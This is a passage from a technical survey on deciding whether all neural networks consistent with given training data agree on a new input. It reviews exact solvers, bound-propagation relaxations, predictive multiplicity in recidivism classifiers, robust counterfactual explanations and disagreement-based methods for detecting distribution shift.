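| 30 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| 70 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

With a single hidden layer, the mixed-integer program failed on all ten sets of 30 images. That network needs only 480 activation variables, but it also has 12,704 weights. *Constraint programming* did better. It assigns values to the weights one by one and abandons a partial assignment when it can deduce that no completion will work. Its model writes each hidden unit's output directly as a function of the weights, so it doesn't need separate variables for those units. Constraint programming solved more sets with two hidden layers than with one,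 perhaps because more networks with two hidden layers fit the data.

A solver that finds fitting networks this quickly could also find witnesses, since a witness only has to fit one more example. The table doesn't show how long it would take to prove that no witness exists, because every success it lists is a network the solver found.

Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith (2020), in *Optimal training of integer-valued neural networks with mixed integer programming*, allow integer weights from −P to P, with P up to 15. They also use objectives that reward accuracy instead of requiring a perfect fit. On 100 MNIST images, one of their programs reached 100% training accuracy in all five runs, taking 31 minutes on average. They also reran two of Toro Icarte's programs, which also optimise the size of the weights or the margins, and neither averaged more than 8.8% training accuracy in two hours.

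Running times rose steeply with more data. On a census data set with a yes-or-no question about income, two of the three programs slowed drastically beyond 200 examples. In another experiment with 800 examples, every run hit the ten-hour limit. These times understate how long an exact answer would take, because the solver could stop as soon as training accuracy was above 90%. One of the programs usually ran faster with a wider range of weights, even though it had more networks to search.

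Thorbjarnarson and Yorke-Smith split 25,000 examples into 250 batches, trained a network on each and averaged the weights, then repeated this with progressively narrower weight ranges. The process took more than five hours, against about five minutes for ordinary training, and reached nearly the same test accuracy. The averaged network fitted 83.6% of the training data. It may not fit any batch exactly, so the method cannot decide whether a network that fits the training data would disagree on a new input.

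Ataei and colleagues trained ReLU networks with real weights using Gurobi, a commercial solver. They call their program linear, but it multiplies weights by activations, so the problem is non-convex. The networks had up to three hidden layers of ten units, and Gurobi had two hours per run to get within 1% of the best possible objective, which combined training error with penalties on network size. On three small data sets about flowers, wines and breast tumours, the remaining gaps were 8.6%, 10.2% and 4.0%. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, the gap was 20.3%.

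Even a gap of zero would not have proved agreement. Ataei and colleagues estimated the bounds on each unit from a relaxed version of the program instead of proving them, so the constraints may exclude networks that belong to the class. The convolutional program, as printed, also restricts every weighted sum to values of 0 or more, which would keep every ReLU unit active and make the network linear on every training example.

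Li, Wang and colleagues translate the training of quantised networks into a form suited to a coherent Ising machine, an optical device that searches for good settings of many two-valued variables. The translation is exact for ReLU networks of any depth. In the September 2026 version, they report 94.95% accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 1.1 bits per weight. They also turn the problem into an equivalent convex one, but note that it is still hard because checking membership in the convex set is intractable. The accuracy result shows that the search found a good network, but answering "no" to this report's question requires proof that no network that fits the training data would disagree on the new input.

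Their paper gives a reason to use an exhaustive method. They construct a ReLU network, larger than the data require, whose consistent weight settings form two separate pieces. A search that starts from f0 and changes the weights gradually, fitting the data at every step, cannot cross between them, but branch and bound covers both.

### Training as one very large linear program

Bienstock, Muñoz and Pokutta (2018), in *Principled Deep Neural Network Training through Linear Programming*, avoid whole-number variables altogether. For networks with weights between −1 and 1, they construct a linear program whose solution gives a network with an average training loss within ε of the smallest possible. It works for many architectures, and we can write it down before seeing the data, then fix some of its variables to the actual examples. For D examples, its size is roughly

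(2𝓛/ε)^(N + n + m) · D,

where N is the number of weights and constants, n and m are the numbers of inputs and outputs, and 𝓛 measures how fast the loss can change. The size is linear in the number of examples but exponential in everything else. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and one output has N = 25, so the exponent is 28. With 𝓛 = 1 and ε = 0.1, the program's size is about 10³⁶ for each example.

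For the disagreement question, the program's size grows faster than linearly in D. We add x to the data with the opposite label and check whether the smallest average loss is still close to 0. Getting one of the D + 1 labels wrong may add only about 1/(D + 1) to the average, so ε has to be smaller than that to detect the error. The size then grows at least like D raised to the power N + n + m + 1. With 1,000 examples, the small network above would need a program of size at least 10⁸⁷.

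### Who receives conflicting predictions

In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) used mixed-integer programs to answer a version of the disagreement question on real data. Their models are linear classifiers that predict whether a person will be rearrested or fail to appear in court. No linear classifier fits such data perfectly, so they call a classifier *competing* if its training error is at most ε above the best one's. The competing classifiers are the half-spaces that make at most k training errors, for some k, and deciding whether any of them disagree on a new input is NP-hard.

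For each person, their program finds the linear classifier with the fewest errors that reverses the best classifier's prediction for that person. If this classifier's error is within ε of the best classifier's, competing classifiers disagree about that person. The program needs one 0-or-1 variable per training example to mark whether the classifier gets that example wrong. Because the absolute values of the weights must add up to 1, the bounds in the constraints are small and certain to be correct, whereas the bounds for a neural network are much looser.

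Marx and colleagues also explain how to use an unfinished run. The program minimises errors, so finding any classifier within the error limit proves disagreement, and a lower bound on errors above that limit proves agreement. If a run ends with neither, that person's status is unknown. Counting the unknown cases first as agreements and then as disagreements gives a range for the total number of disagreements.

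They examined eight data sets with 5,380 to 114,522 people and about 20 features each. With ε set to 1 percentage point, between 4% and 53% of people received conflicting predictions, depending on the data set. In one, based on the COMPAS risk-score data from Florida, the figure was 44%, and a single competing classifier could reverse 17% of predictions. In another, on rearrest for violent crime, competing classifiers disagreed about 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants.

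The solver had six hours to cover every person in each data set. For the smallest set, that is only a few seconds per person, which is feasible partly because the classifier found for one person is a useful starting point for the next.

On the COMPAS data, they also tried a method that needs less computation, training 1,100 linear classifiers with different penalties on the weights and counting disagreements among the good ones. This found conflicting predictions for only 10% of people, compared with 44% for the exact method. The disagreements found by sampling give an inner bound on the disagreement region, which here missed more than three-quarters of it.

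Even on a small data set, equally accurate classifiers can disagree about every person. Marx and colleagues describe 100 people with two yes-or-no features, 25 with each combination, where the label is + if exactly one feature is present. No linear classifier gets all four groups right. Four linear classifiers tie for best, each wrong about a different group, so every person receives a + from some of them and a − from others.

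*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the approach to predicted risks, which can differ even when the predicted labels are the same. In one of its examples, two classifiers make identical yes-or-no predictions, but one gives a person a risk of 9.3% and the other gives the same person 40.0%.

*Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) argues that the programs of Marx and colleagues are slow and work only for linear classifiers. Answering the same question for a neural network would require the copies of hidden units described above as well as one error variable per example.

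## Relaxations that prove all networks in a set of weights agree

Mixed-integer programs for the disagreement question quickly become too large to solve. An approach that needs less computation ignores the training data at first. We start from the trained network, let each weight vary within a small interval, and compute an outer bound on the output at the new input x, which is a range certain to contain the output for every setting in this *box* of weights. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold between two labels, every network in the box gives x the same label.

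### Intervals

*Interval propagation* computes the range layer by layer. The new input is known, so limits on the first layer's weights give limits on each weighted sum. The function max(0, z) never decreases as z grows, so applying it to both limits gives limits on the unit's output. From the second layer on, each product multiplies an interval for a weight by an interval for an output of the previous layer.

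*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) uses a fast formula to bound the product of a weight and a unit's output. If the weight lies within r of a, and the unit's output lies within s of h, their product lies within |a|·s + r·|h| + r·s of a·h. Bounding the network's output this way takes at most four times as much computation as running the network.

Take f(x) = a·max(0, w·x), with a and w each between 0.9 and 1.1. At x = 2 the hidden unit's output lies between 1.8 and 2.2, so f(2) lies between 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 and 1.1 × 2.2 = 2.42. Some network in the box reaches each end. The fast formula gives 1.58 to 2.42, which is slightly wider because its range is always symmetric around the product of the centres.

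In larger networks, intervals don't track how units depend on one another. Suppose a unit's output h lies between 1.8 and 2.2, the next layer computes h + 1 and h, and the network outputs their difference. That difference is always 1, but intervals give a range of 0.6 to 1.4. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, study uncertain inputs and find that intervals are far from optimal even when every unit is linear.

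Interval bounds get looser as networks get wider and deeper. Suppose each unit receives 100 values through weights of size 0.1, and each value is uncertain by r. The bounds must allow for all the errors pushing in the same direction, so the unit's uncertainty is 100 × 0.1 × r = 10r. If every unit stays active, five such layers multiply the uncertainty by 100,000, although independent errors would mostly cancel. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that intervals on the early layers' weights contribute most to the final range. In a deep network, the bound may be useful only if those weights can barely vary.

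### Linear bounds

*Linear bound propagation* keeps more information. For each unit, it stores a lower and an upper bound on the unit's value, each a linear function of the uncertain quantities. In the example with h + 1 and h, the terms in h cancel and the bound is exactly 1.

Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, automated this method for general network architectures. Their software, auto_LiRPA, handles weights and inputs the same way, so either can vary. If a ReLU unit's weighted sum z lies between L < 0 and U > 0, the line U(z − L)/(U − L) is an upper bound on max(0, z), and the line αz is a lower bound for any α between 0 and 1. In the tighter version of the method, bounding each layer takes a separate backward pass through all the earlier layers, so the amount of computation grows roughly with the square of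 the depth.

Uncertain weights also create products of unknowns. The four linear inequalities that solvers use in place of such a product are called *McCormick inequalities*. For v = a·h, with a between 0.9 and 1.1 and h between 1.8 and 2.2, they are:

- v ≥ 0.9h + 1.8a − 1.62
- v ≥ 1.1h + 2.2a − 2.42
- v ≤ 1.1h + 1.8a − 1.98
- v ≤ 0.9h + 2.2a − 1.98

The first inequality follows from (a − 0.9)(h − 1.8) ≥ 0, and the others from similar products. The bound from each pair of inequalities differs from the true product by at most 0.02, a quarter of the product of the two interval widths. The intervals for h widen with depth, so this error grows too.

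### The exact range over a box

For one input, a mixed-integer program can avoid these products if every weight has its own interval and is used on only one connection. A ReLU unit's output t is never negative, so a weight between L and U contributes between L·t and U·t to the next unit. Both limits are linear in t, and the program needs no variables for the weights. As in verification, it needs one 0-or-1 variable for each undecided hidden unit. The range is exact because each weight affects only one contribution, so we can choose it to reach any value between the limits.

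Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (*Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, 2024) prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether two networks in a box give the same input different labels. Their hardness proof encodes the truth values of a 3-SAT formula's variables in selected weights. To show that the problem is in NP, they use the two networks as the short proof, but they don't show that suitable weights can be written down in a short form. The program above fills this gap for ReLU networks. Wurm studies a more general problem, in which the input can also vary, and leaves its complexity open for networks without shared weights.

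### Putting the training data back

Suppose the training data include f(1) = 1. Then every network in the box that fits the data has a·w = 1, so f(2) = 2. The range from 1.62 to 2.42 was already exact for the box, so a tighter relaxation of the network would not have narrowed it. The range is wide because the box includes networks that don't fit the data, such as a = w = 0.9, which outputs 0.81 at x = 1. If the label depended on whether the output reaches 1.8, the bound would fail to prove agreement, even though all the networks in the box that fit the data agree.

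Adding a second copy of the network for the training example doesn't help if the method eliminates the weights from both copies. Then a can be 1.1 in the copy for x = 1 and 0.9 in the copy for x = 2, and f(2) can still be 1.62. The method has to constrain both copies to have the same weights.

| How the method uses f(1) = 1 | Range for f(2) |
|---|---|
| It ignores the example | 1.62 to 2.42 |
| It splits the box into 16 pieces and discards those that cannot fit | 1.805 to 2.205 |
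| It applies McCormick inequalities to both copies | 1.962 to 2.038 |
| It uses a semidefinite relaxation | exactly 2 |

*Splitting.* We cut the intervals for a and w into four equal parts, which gives 16 smaller boxes. In eight of them, the interval for f(1) excludes 1, so no network in those boxes fits the data. The range in the table covers the other eight. Finer cuts bring the range as close to 2 as we like, but cutting 100 weights into four parts each gives about 10⁶⁰ boxes. Cutting only some of the weights gives fewer boxes but a wider range.

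*McCormick inequalities.* Requiring the product of a and w to equal 1 confines a + w to between 1.99 and about 2.009. A linear program then finds the limits on f(2). This program has no 0-or-1 variables, so it can be solved in polynomial time, but it needs four inequalities for every product in every copy. With 100 hidden units, ten outputs and 1,000 training examples, the last layer alone needs four million inequalities.

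We can get the same limits without a linear program by using multipliers, as in the agreement certificates for half-spaces. For any number λ, every consistent network satisfies

f(2) = f(2) − λ·(f(1) − 1).

We then bound the right-hand side over the whole box. With λ = 1.8, linear bounds give a lower bound of 1.962. Any λ gives a valid bound, so an optimiser can search for good multipliers, one per training example, and stop at any time. Each attempt requires a pass through the training set. Plain intervals with the same λ give only 1.242, which is worse than ignoring the data, because they don't capture the relationship between f(1) and f(2).

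A *semidefinite relaxation* replaces each product of two unknowns with a single variable. The variables form a square table with rows and columns for 1, a and w, where the entry in row a and column w stands for a·w. In a true table of products, every entry equals its row's value times its column's value. The relaxation requires only that the table be *positive semidefinite*, which means that for any choice of numbers cᵢ, multiplying each entry by the numbers cᵢ and cⱼ for its row and column and adding up the results never gives a negative total. In our box the hidden unit is always active, so f(1) is the entry for a·w and f(2) is twice that entry. The training example therefore fixes f(2) at 2.

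For a larger network, the table also needs a row for every hidden unit on every example. The earlier network with 25 weights and constants has six hidden units, so with 1,000 training examples its table has about 6,000 rows and 18 million distinct entries. Deeper networks multiply more unknowns together, and *polynomial optimisation* extends the table to cover these products. If all the unknowns are bounded, the ranges it gives approach the true range as the number of factors allowed in each product increases. But adding a row for each product of two unknowns gives even the six-unit network a table with 18 million rows. Xu and colleagues report that for uncertain inputs, linear bounds typically scale much better than semidefinite methods.

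### Networks outside the box

A bound computed without the training data proves that all networks in the box agree, whether or not they fit that data. It proves nothing about networks outside the box that fit the data.

Recall the network with one input and two hidden units that must output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Suppose training produced max(0, x), with all the second unit's weights equal to 0, and let every weight and constant vary by at most r. Interval bounds show that the output at x = 2 is at least 2 − 6r, so if r is below 0.25, every network in the box outputs more than 1/2. If r is at least 1.25, the box also contains max(0, x) − 1.25·max(0, 1.25x − 1.25), which fits both examples but outputs 0.4375 at x = 2. For r from 0.25 up to 1.25, the interval bound doesn't settle whether every network in the box that fits the examples outputs more than 1/2.

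Reordering a network's hidden units also moves it out of a small box, because the units exchange weights, but a proof for one box carries over to every reordered copy of it. Networks from other training runs are a greater concern because they can compute different functions. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) discusses a conjecture that, after suitable reordering, a straight line through weight space joins any two separately trained networks without the training loss rising much. It notes that tests of the conjecture often need very wide networks to succeed. Even if the conjecture is true, the line may be much longer than any box we can bound, and networks that all fit the training data may still disagree on x.

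### How large a network and box can be

Researchers have recently proved agreement in experiments for boxes roughly as wide as the error from rounding weights, often varying one layer at a time. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) starts with this one-layer case and bounds how far the gap between two classes' scores can change. *ModelStar* (Zubair, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) instead uses *star sets*. A star set is a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, where the coefficients satisfy linear inequalities. If only one layer varies and the input is fixed, that layer's outputs are linear in its weights, and a star set represents them exactly. If several layers vary, the outputs involve products of unknowns, and the star set becomes an outer bound.

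Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, tested ModelStar on a classifier of handwritten digits with five hidden layers of 256 to 1,024 units. They let all the weights of one layer vary by up to a set amount, from 0.05% to 0.4% of that layer's weight range. These amounts match the rounding error from storing the weights in 10 down to 7 bits. When the fourth layer's weights could vary by 0.2%, ModelStar proved that 69 of 100 test images keep their correct label, while an older method based on linear bounds proved this for 13. The status of the other 31 images is unknown. Tumlin and colleagues report that wide layers, or several varying layers, enlarge the star sets and slow the linear programs in later layers.

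Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest box of weights in which every network keeps at least a given accuracy on a set of examples, and then restrict later training to that box. To search with gradients, they replace accuracy with a smooth substitute, so that the interval bound changes smoothly with the sides of the box. As a final check, they compute the certified accuracy itself.

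Their method needs some slack in the fit. If the network must satisfy f(1) = 1 exactly, the consistent weights lie on the curve a·w = 1, which contains no box of positive width. Classification usually leaves enough slack. Computing the box took about 13 seconds for a handwritten-digit network with two small convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, while ordinary training on the same two tasks took 16 seconds in total. For photographs and text, they kept a large pretrained network fixed and let only the classifier on top vary. If that classifier is a single linear layer, the two linear programs described for half-spaces decide disagreement exactly, accounting for the training data without needing a box.

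### Explanations that should survive retraining

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to an input that would have changed a model's decision. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their credit rating had been medium. If the bank retrains its model while the applicant improves the rating, the old and new networks may disagree on the improved application, with the old one accepting it and the new one rejecting it.

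In 2023, Jiang and colleagues proposed accepting a counterfactual explanation only if every network with weights in a box around the current weights gives the changed input the desired classification. They compute the range of outputs with a mixed-integer program in which the weights are intervals. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) continues this approach, with guarantees for every weight change up to a given size.

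Marzari and colleagues tested how well such boxes match actual retraining. For each of four data sets, they trained a small classifier on half the data, generated 50 explanations with Jiang and colleagues' method, and then trained a second classifier on all the data.

| Data set | Weight change covered by the proof | Largest weight change after retraining | Explanations still valid |
|---|---|---|---|
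| Diabetes | 0.11 | 0.27 | 100% |
| no2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 100% |
| Small-business loans | 0.11 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Credit | 0.05 | 1.28 | 100% |

Retraining moved the weights out of the box on every data set, so the proofs didn't apply to the new classifiers, but all the explanations still held. The retrained networks agreed far more widely than the bounds could prove, much as Attri and Guth's separately trained image classifiers did when the labels were true.

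Marzari and colleagues conclude that worst-case bounds can be too strict for this use, so they sample networks from the box instead. If 1,378 random networks all approve the changed input, then with 99.9% confidence at least 99.5% of the networks in the box approve it. Explanations chosen this way required smaller changes from the applicant on all four data sets. After retraining, all of them remained valid on three data sets, and 94% remained valid on the credit data.

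For the disagreement question, however, sampling gives only an inner bound, because the remaining 0.5% of the box may contain a network that disagrees. Sampling also does not use the training data, and if the network must fit the data exactly, a random setting of the weights almost never will. In our example, the probability that random values of a and w satisfy a·w = 1 is zero.

### What training can reach

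A different kind of bound follows the training procedure. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) compute a set guaranteed to contain all the weights that training could produce if an attacker altered some of the data. Starting from known weights, the method bounds the gradients at each step over the current set of weights and all permitted alterations, then uses those bounds to compute the set for the next step. If every network in the final set gives x the same label, no permitted alteration can change that label.

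The difficulty is that errors accumulate over the steps. Take a model w·x that starts at w = 0, with the examples (1, 1) and (2, y), where the attacker can choose any y from 1.8 to 2.2. With half the squared error as the loss, averaged over the examples, and a step size of 0.1, each step replaces w by

w − 0.05·(5w − 1 − 2y) = 0.75w + 0.05 + 0.1y.

After many steps, w settles between 0.92 and 1.08. Plain intervals applied to the left-hand form treat its two occurrences of w as unrelated, so each step multiplies the interval's width by 1.25 and adds 0.04. After 30 steps the interval is about 129 wide, while the true width is 0.16.

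Sosnin and colleagues demonstrate their bounds on autonomous driving and medical images. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) applies one framework to poisoned data, removing the influence of chosen training examples, and differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. Wicker and colleagues have also certified private predictions for models trained by gradient descent.

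These bounds concern what one training procedure would do with different data. If the data, the starting weights and the order of the examples are fixed, training reaches a single network, however many others fit the data. Even if we could prove that adding x to the training set with the opposite label would leave the trained network's answer on x unchanged, we would know only that this training run cannot find a witness, and one might still exist.

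## Searching for a network that disagrees

A relaxation can prove that no consistent network disagrees on x, while a search looks for one that does. To search, we add x to the training set with the label opposite to f0(x) and run ordinary training. Any network that fits the enlarged set is a witness. If training doesn't find one, the question stays open because one may still exist.

A search can miss a simple witness. Suppose a network with one input and two hidden units must output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Training has produced max(0, x), with all the second unit's weights equal to 0, and we keep training to push the output at x = 2 below 1/2. Gradient descent changes a weight only if a small change in that weight alone affects the error. The second unit's outgoing weight multiplies an output of 0, and its incoming weights affect the network's output only through an outgoing weight of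 0, so none of them ever changes. The first unit alone cannot fit both training points and output less than 1/2 at x = 2. The search therefore fails, although max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1) is a witness with the same architecture.

### The SG-network

The SG-network of Cohn and colleagues looks for the whole region of disagreement rather than testing one input. It trains two networks on the same examples. The "most specific" network, s, should label as few other inputs positive as possible, and the "most general" network, g, should label as many positive as possible. The learner then requests labels only for inputs on which s and g differ.

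To train s, the procedure alternates between two kinds of step:

- It takes a training example and adjusts the weights in the usual way, with learning rate η.
- It draws a random unlabelled input, treats it as a negative example and adjusts the weights with the smaller rate 0.75·e·η, where e is the squared error that the network has just made on the training example.

As s comes to fit the data, e shrinks, which reduces the influence of the unlabelled inputs. Without this adjustment, the made-up negative labels would outweigh the real labels. The procedure for g is the same, except that it labels the random inputs positive.

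If s and g both fit the data, the inputs on which they differ belong to the disagreement region but may not make up all of it. Suppose the models are upright rectangles in the (u, v) plane, which may extend to infinity, and the data are a positive example at (0, 0) and a negative one at (2, 2). The two most general rectangles that fit are the set of points with u < 2 and the set with v < 2. If g is the first of these, both s and g label (3, 1) negative, but the second labels it positive.

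In an earlier account of the method, *Training Connectionist Networks with Queries and Selective Sampling*, Atlas, Cohn and colleagues point out that training may not reach the most specific network, s, or the most general network, g, in a reasonable time, since fitting a network is NP-complete. For a learner requesting labels, a poor s or g only wastes some requests. Proving disagreement requires first checking that both networks fit every training example.

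In the task with two triangles, the SG-network consistently beat random sampling, while querying wherever a single network was uncertain gave erratic results. The second task was to learn a threshold function of 25 inputs. According to the curves Cohn and colleagues fitted to their results, the error after 100 examples was about 20% with random sampling and 12% with the SG-network. After 150 examples, it was 13% with random sampling and 4% with the SG-network.

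In the third task, a network had to predict whether an electrical power system would be secure under given loads. Labeling each example was slow because it required solving a system of equations. Cohn and colleagues started with 500 random examples, added a single batch chosen by the SG-network, and compared the result with training on the same total number of random examples.

| Total examples | Error, all chosen at random | Error, last batch chosen by the SG-network |
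|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5.47% | 5.17% |
| 2,500 | 4.82% | 4.21% |

Atlas and colleagues describe the gain in the first row as more than 10.7% of the error, but their figures give 5.5%. The gain in the second row is about 12.6%. In a separate power-system test with 3,000 examples, they report that the error fell from 0.86% to 0.56%.

### How much the other label costs

A plain "yes" treats all disagreements alike, but some require a much worse fit to the training data than others. In the bracket example, brackets held at 10 and 20 kilograms and broke at 50 and 60, so every consistent rule predicts a break at 55 and at 70. A cutoff that predicts a bracket holds at 55 must misclassify only the test at 50, while one that predicts it holds at 70 must misclassify two of the four tests.

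El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, call this increase in training error the *disbelief index*. It is the lowest training error of any model forced to give x the other label, minus the lowest training error without that constraint. The index is 0 at 35 kilograms, 25% at 55 and 50% at 70. Marx and colleagues computed the same quantity for linear classifiers and compared it with an error tolerance ε.

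Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, use the index to decide when a classifier should abstain on noisy data. The classifier answers only if the index exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of examples and on the VC dimension, a measure of how rich a class is (d + 1 for half-spaces with d features). With high probability, all its answers then match those of the best classifier in the class. The threshold is very conservative. With 10 features, 10,000 examples and the confidence parameter set to 0.05, the training error must rise by about 55 percentage points before the classifier answers. Lowering that to 5 points takes about two million examples.

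In practice, Wiener and El-Yaniv rank test inputs by their index and abstain on the lowest first. Finding the half-space with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so they approximate it with a support vector machine, a linear or kernel classifier that balances a wide margin against training errors. They set a very high penalty on errors and add x to the training set with the forced label, giving it ten times the weight of all the training examples together. They repeat this on 11 random resamples of the data and take the median.

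They compared this ranking with the usual one, distance from the boundary, on six medical data sets with 100 training examples each. For linear classifiers, the index gave a better trade-off between abstentions and errors on five data sets and tied statistically on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data, abstaining by distance never brought the error below 8%, however many inputs the classifier declined, while abstaining by the index brought it steadily down to zero. A high approximate index still proves nothing, because a better optimiser might find a model that gives x the other label with less training error.

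*Predictive normalized maximum likelihood* (pNML), which Yaniv Fogel and Meir Feder proposed in 2018, uses predicted probabilities instead of error counts. For each possible label of x, we add x with that label to the training set, refit the model to maximize the probability of the whole set, and record the probability that the refitted model gives that label. These probabilities come from different models, so they can add up to more than 1. Dividing each by their sum K gives the final prediction, and log K measures how undetermined the data leave the label of x.

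For example, suppose a model has one adjustable probability of "+" for group A and another for group B. The training data contain three positive examples from A and none from B.

| New input | Refitted with "+" | Refitted with "−" | K | Final probability of "+" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From group A | 1 | 1/4 | 1.25 | 80% |
| From group B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |

With two labels, K = 2 means that the model can be refit to predict either label with certainty. If we refit a large network without restriction, K is close to the number of labels on every new input, and the prediction is close to uniform. To get a useful answer, we have to restrict the refit, for instance to the last few layers or a few training steps, and K then depends on which restriction we choose.

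### Training to disagree on many inputs at once

Some methods train a second network to contradict the first on a whole batch of unlabelled inputs. They usually do this to find out whether the inputs differ from the training data in a way that makes the first network unreliable.

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) built such a test, the Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. They take a trained classifier f and train new classifiers of the same type to fit the training data while disagreeing with f on a small batch Q of new inputs. If there are only two labels, they train on Q with f's predicted labels flipped. For more than two, they use a loss on Q that is lowest when the new classifier spreads its probability evenly over all the labels except the one f predicts.

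The weight on disagreement is 1/(|Q| + 1), where |Q| is the number of inputs in the batch. If the batch has 50 inputs, contradicting f on all of them counts for 50/51, less than the 1 for getting one more training example right. This doesn't guarantee that the new classifiers fit every training example, because Ginsberg and colleagues minimise a smooth substitute for the count of right and wrong answers. They check accuracy on held-out data and stop training if it drops by more than 5%.

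Up to five classifiers are trained in turn, each to disagree with f on the inputs where all the earlier ones still agree with it. The test measures the fraction of the batch on which at least one classifier disagrees with f. Ginsberg and colleagues repeat the procedure on 100 batches of ordinary data, and report a shift if the new batch produces more disagreement than 95% of those. The table shows how often this test and the best of seven other methods detected a real shift.

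| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs to a newer collection of similar ones | 37% / 33% | 54% / 52% | 83% / 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 97% / 42% | 100% / 62% | 96% / 89% |
| Heart-disease records from other health systems | 24% / 15% | 57% / 51% | 82% / 98% |

A variant that measures how spread out the classifiers' predictions are did better on the heart-disease records, with 45%, 88% and 100%.

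D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, uses disagreement to make a second network rely on different features. Ordinary training tends to pick the simplest feature that separates the classes, which may be misleading on new data. Pagliardini and colleagues train a first network normally. They then train a second one on the same data with an extra penalty on each unlabelled input, equal to

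−log(p·(1 − q) + (1 − p)·q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two networks give to the first of two labels. If p = 0.9, the penalty is 1.71 when q = 0.9 and 0.20 when q = 0.1. In their illustration, one network recognises a crane by a single conspicuous feature. The second network must contradict it on another picture that shares that feature, so it learns to use the beak and the red throat pouch instead. They train the networks one after the other because training both together was unstable.

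*Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) also uses unlabelled inputs to learn several ways of fitting the training data, but it adds a second stage that uses a few labels from the new data to find out which is right.

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use disagreement to estimate how often a classifier h will be wrong on new data. They train a *critic* to agree with h on data like the training set and disagree with it on the new inputs. The *disagreement discrepancy* is the critic's rate of disagreement with h on the new inputs minus its rate on the training-like data. Their bound on h's error on the new inputs is h's error on the training-like data, plus the critic's discrepancy, plus a term for sampling error. If h is wrong on 5% of the training-like data, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of that data and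 30% of the new inputs, the discrepancy is 28 points. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 2.7 points, so the bound is 5 + 28 + 2.7 = 35.7%.

The bound depends on the assumption that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the one between h and the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because training picks the critic to contradict h as much as possible, while the true labels aren't chosen to contradict h. They have to assume this of the critic that training finds, because finding the best critic is intractable and a poor search would make the bound too low. In their experiments on image data sets, the bound held almost every time, even when accuracy dropped by as much as 70%.

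The bound uses only linear critics, which take as input either the features of the trained network h or its output scores. If any large network could serve as a critic, some critic would agree with h on all the old data and disagree with it on every new input, and the bound would be useless.

### What an exact optimiser would guarantee

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee for this kind of search. Their algorithm, Rejectron, assumes a procedure that always finds a model in the class with the fewest errors on any labelled data set. It receives n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs:

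1. Fit a model h to the training examples.
2. Build a data set that contains every training example n + 1 times with the label h gives it, and every test input not yet rejected once with the opposite label. Find the model c with the fewest errors on it.
3. If c disagrees with h on at most a fraction ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected, stop. Otherwise, reject every input on which c and h differ and return to step 2.

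With n + 1 copies of each training example, one training error is penalized more than agreeing with h on every test input, so c always fits the training data. Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

The guarantee requires that the labels are correct and that the true function f belongs to the class. Suppose the algorithm stopped while h was wrong on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, not counting errors on rejected inputs. Since f fits the training data and disagrees with h wherever h is wrong, the exact optimiser would have found a model that disagrees at least as much, and the algorithm would have continued. So the error is at most ε, even if an adversary who knows h picked the test inputs. The algorithm also rejects few inputs from the same source as the training data, because it never rejects a training example.

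With a suitable ε, both rates are at most

√((2d/n)·log₂ 2n) + (1/n)·log₂(1/δ)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where d is the VC dimension. For half-spaces with 10 features and δ = 0.05, that is about 18% for 10,000 examples and 2% for a million. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that for some classes no algorithm can do much better.

Every input that Rejectron rejects lies in the disagreement region, because h and c both fit the data. It accepts the rest, some of which may also lie in the region. The consistent selective strategy in El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 paper rejects the whole region and never errs, but on some data it has to reject every new input. Rejectron allows a small error rate so that it can answer on most ordinary inputs.

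Nobody has an efficient exact optimiser for neural networks, so training can miss a model that disagrees. Rejectron can then stop too early, and the bound on its error no longer holds. The repeated data set also has about 100 million entries for 10,000 examples, and Ginsberg and colleagues developed their weighting to avoid those copies. In their experiments on handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues use a simplified version of Rejectron that trains a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, so they don't test the search for disagreement.

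### When the search nearly always succeeds

If a network is large enough to memorise its training set, finding another setting of its weights that fits the data but disagrees on a new input x reveals little about x, because the same search would succeed on nearly any input.

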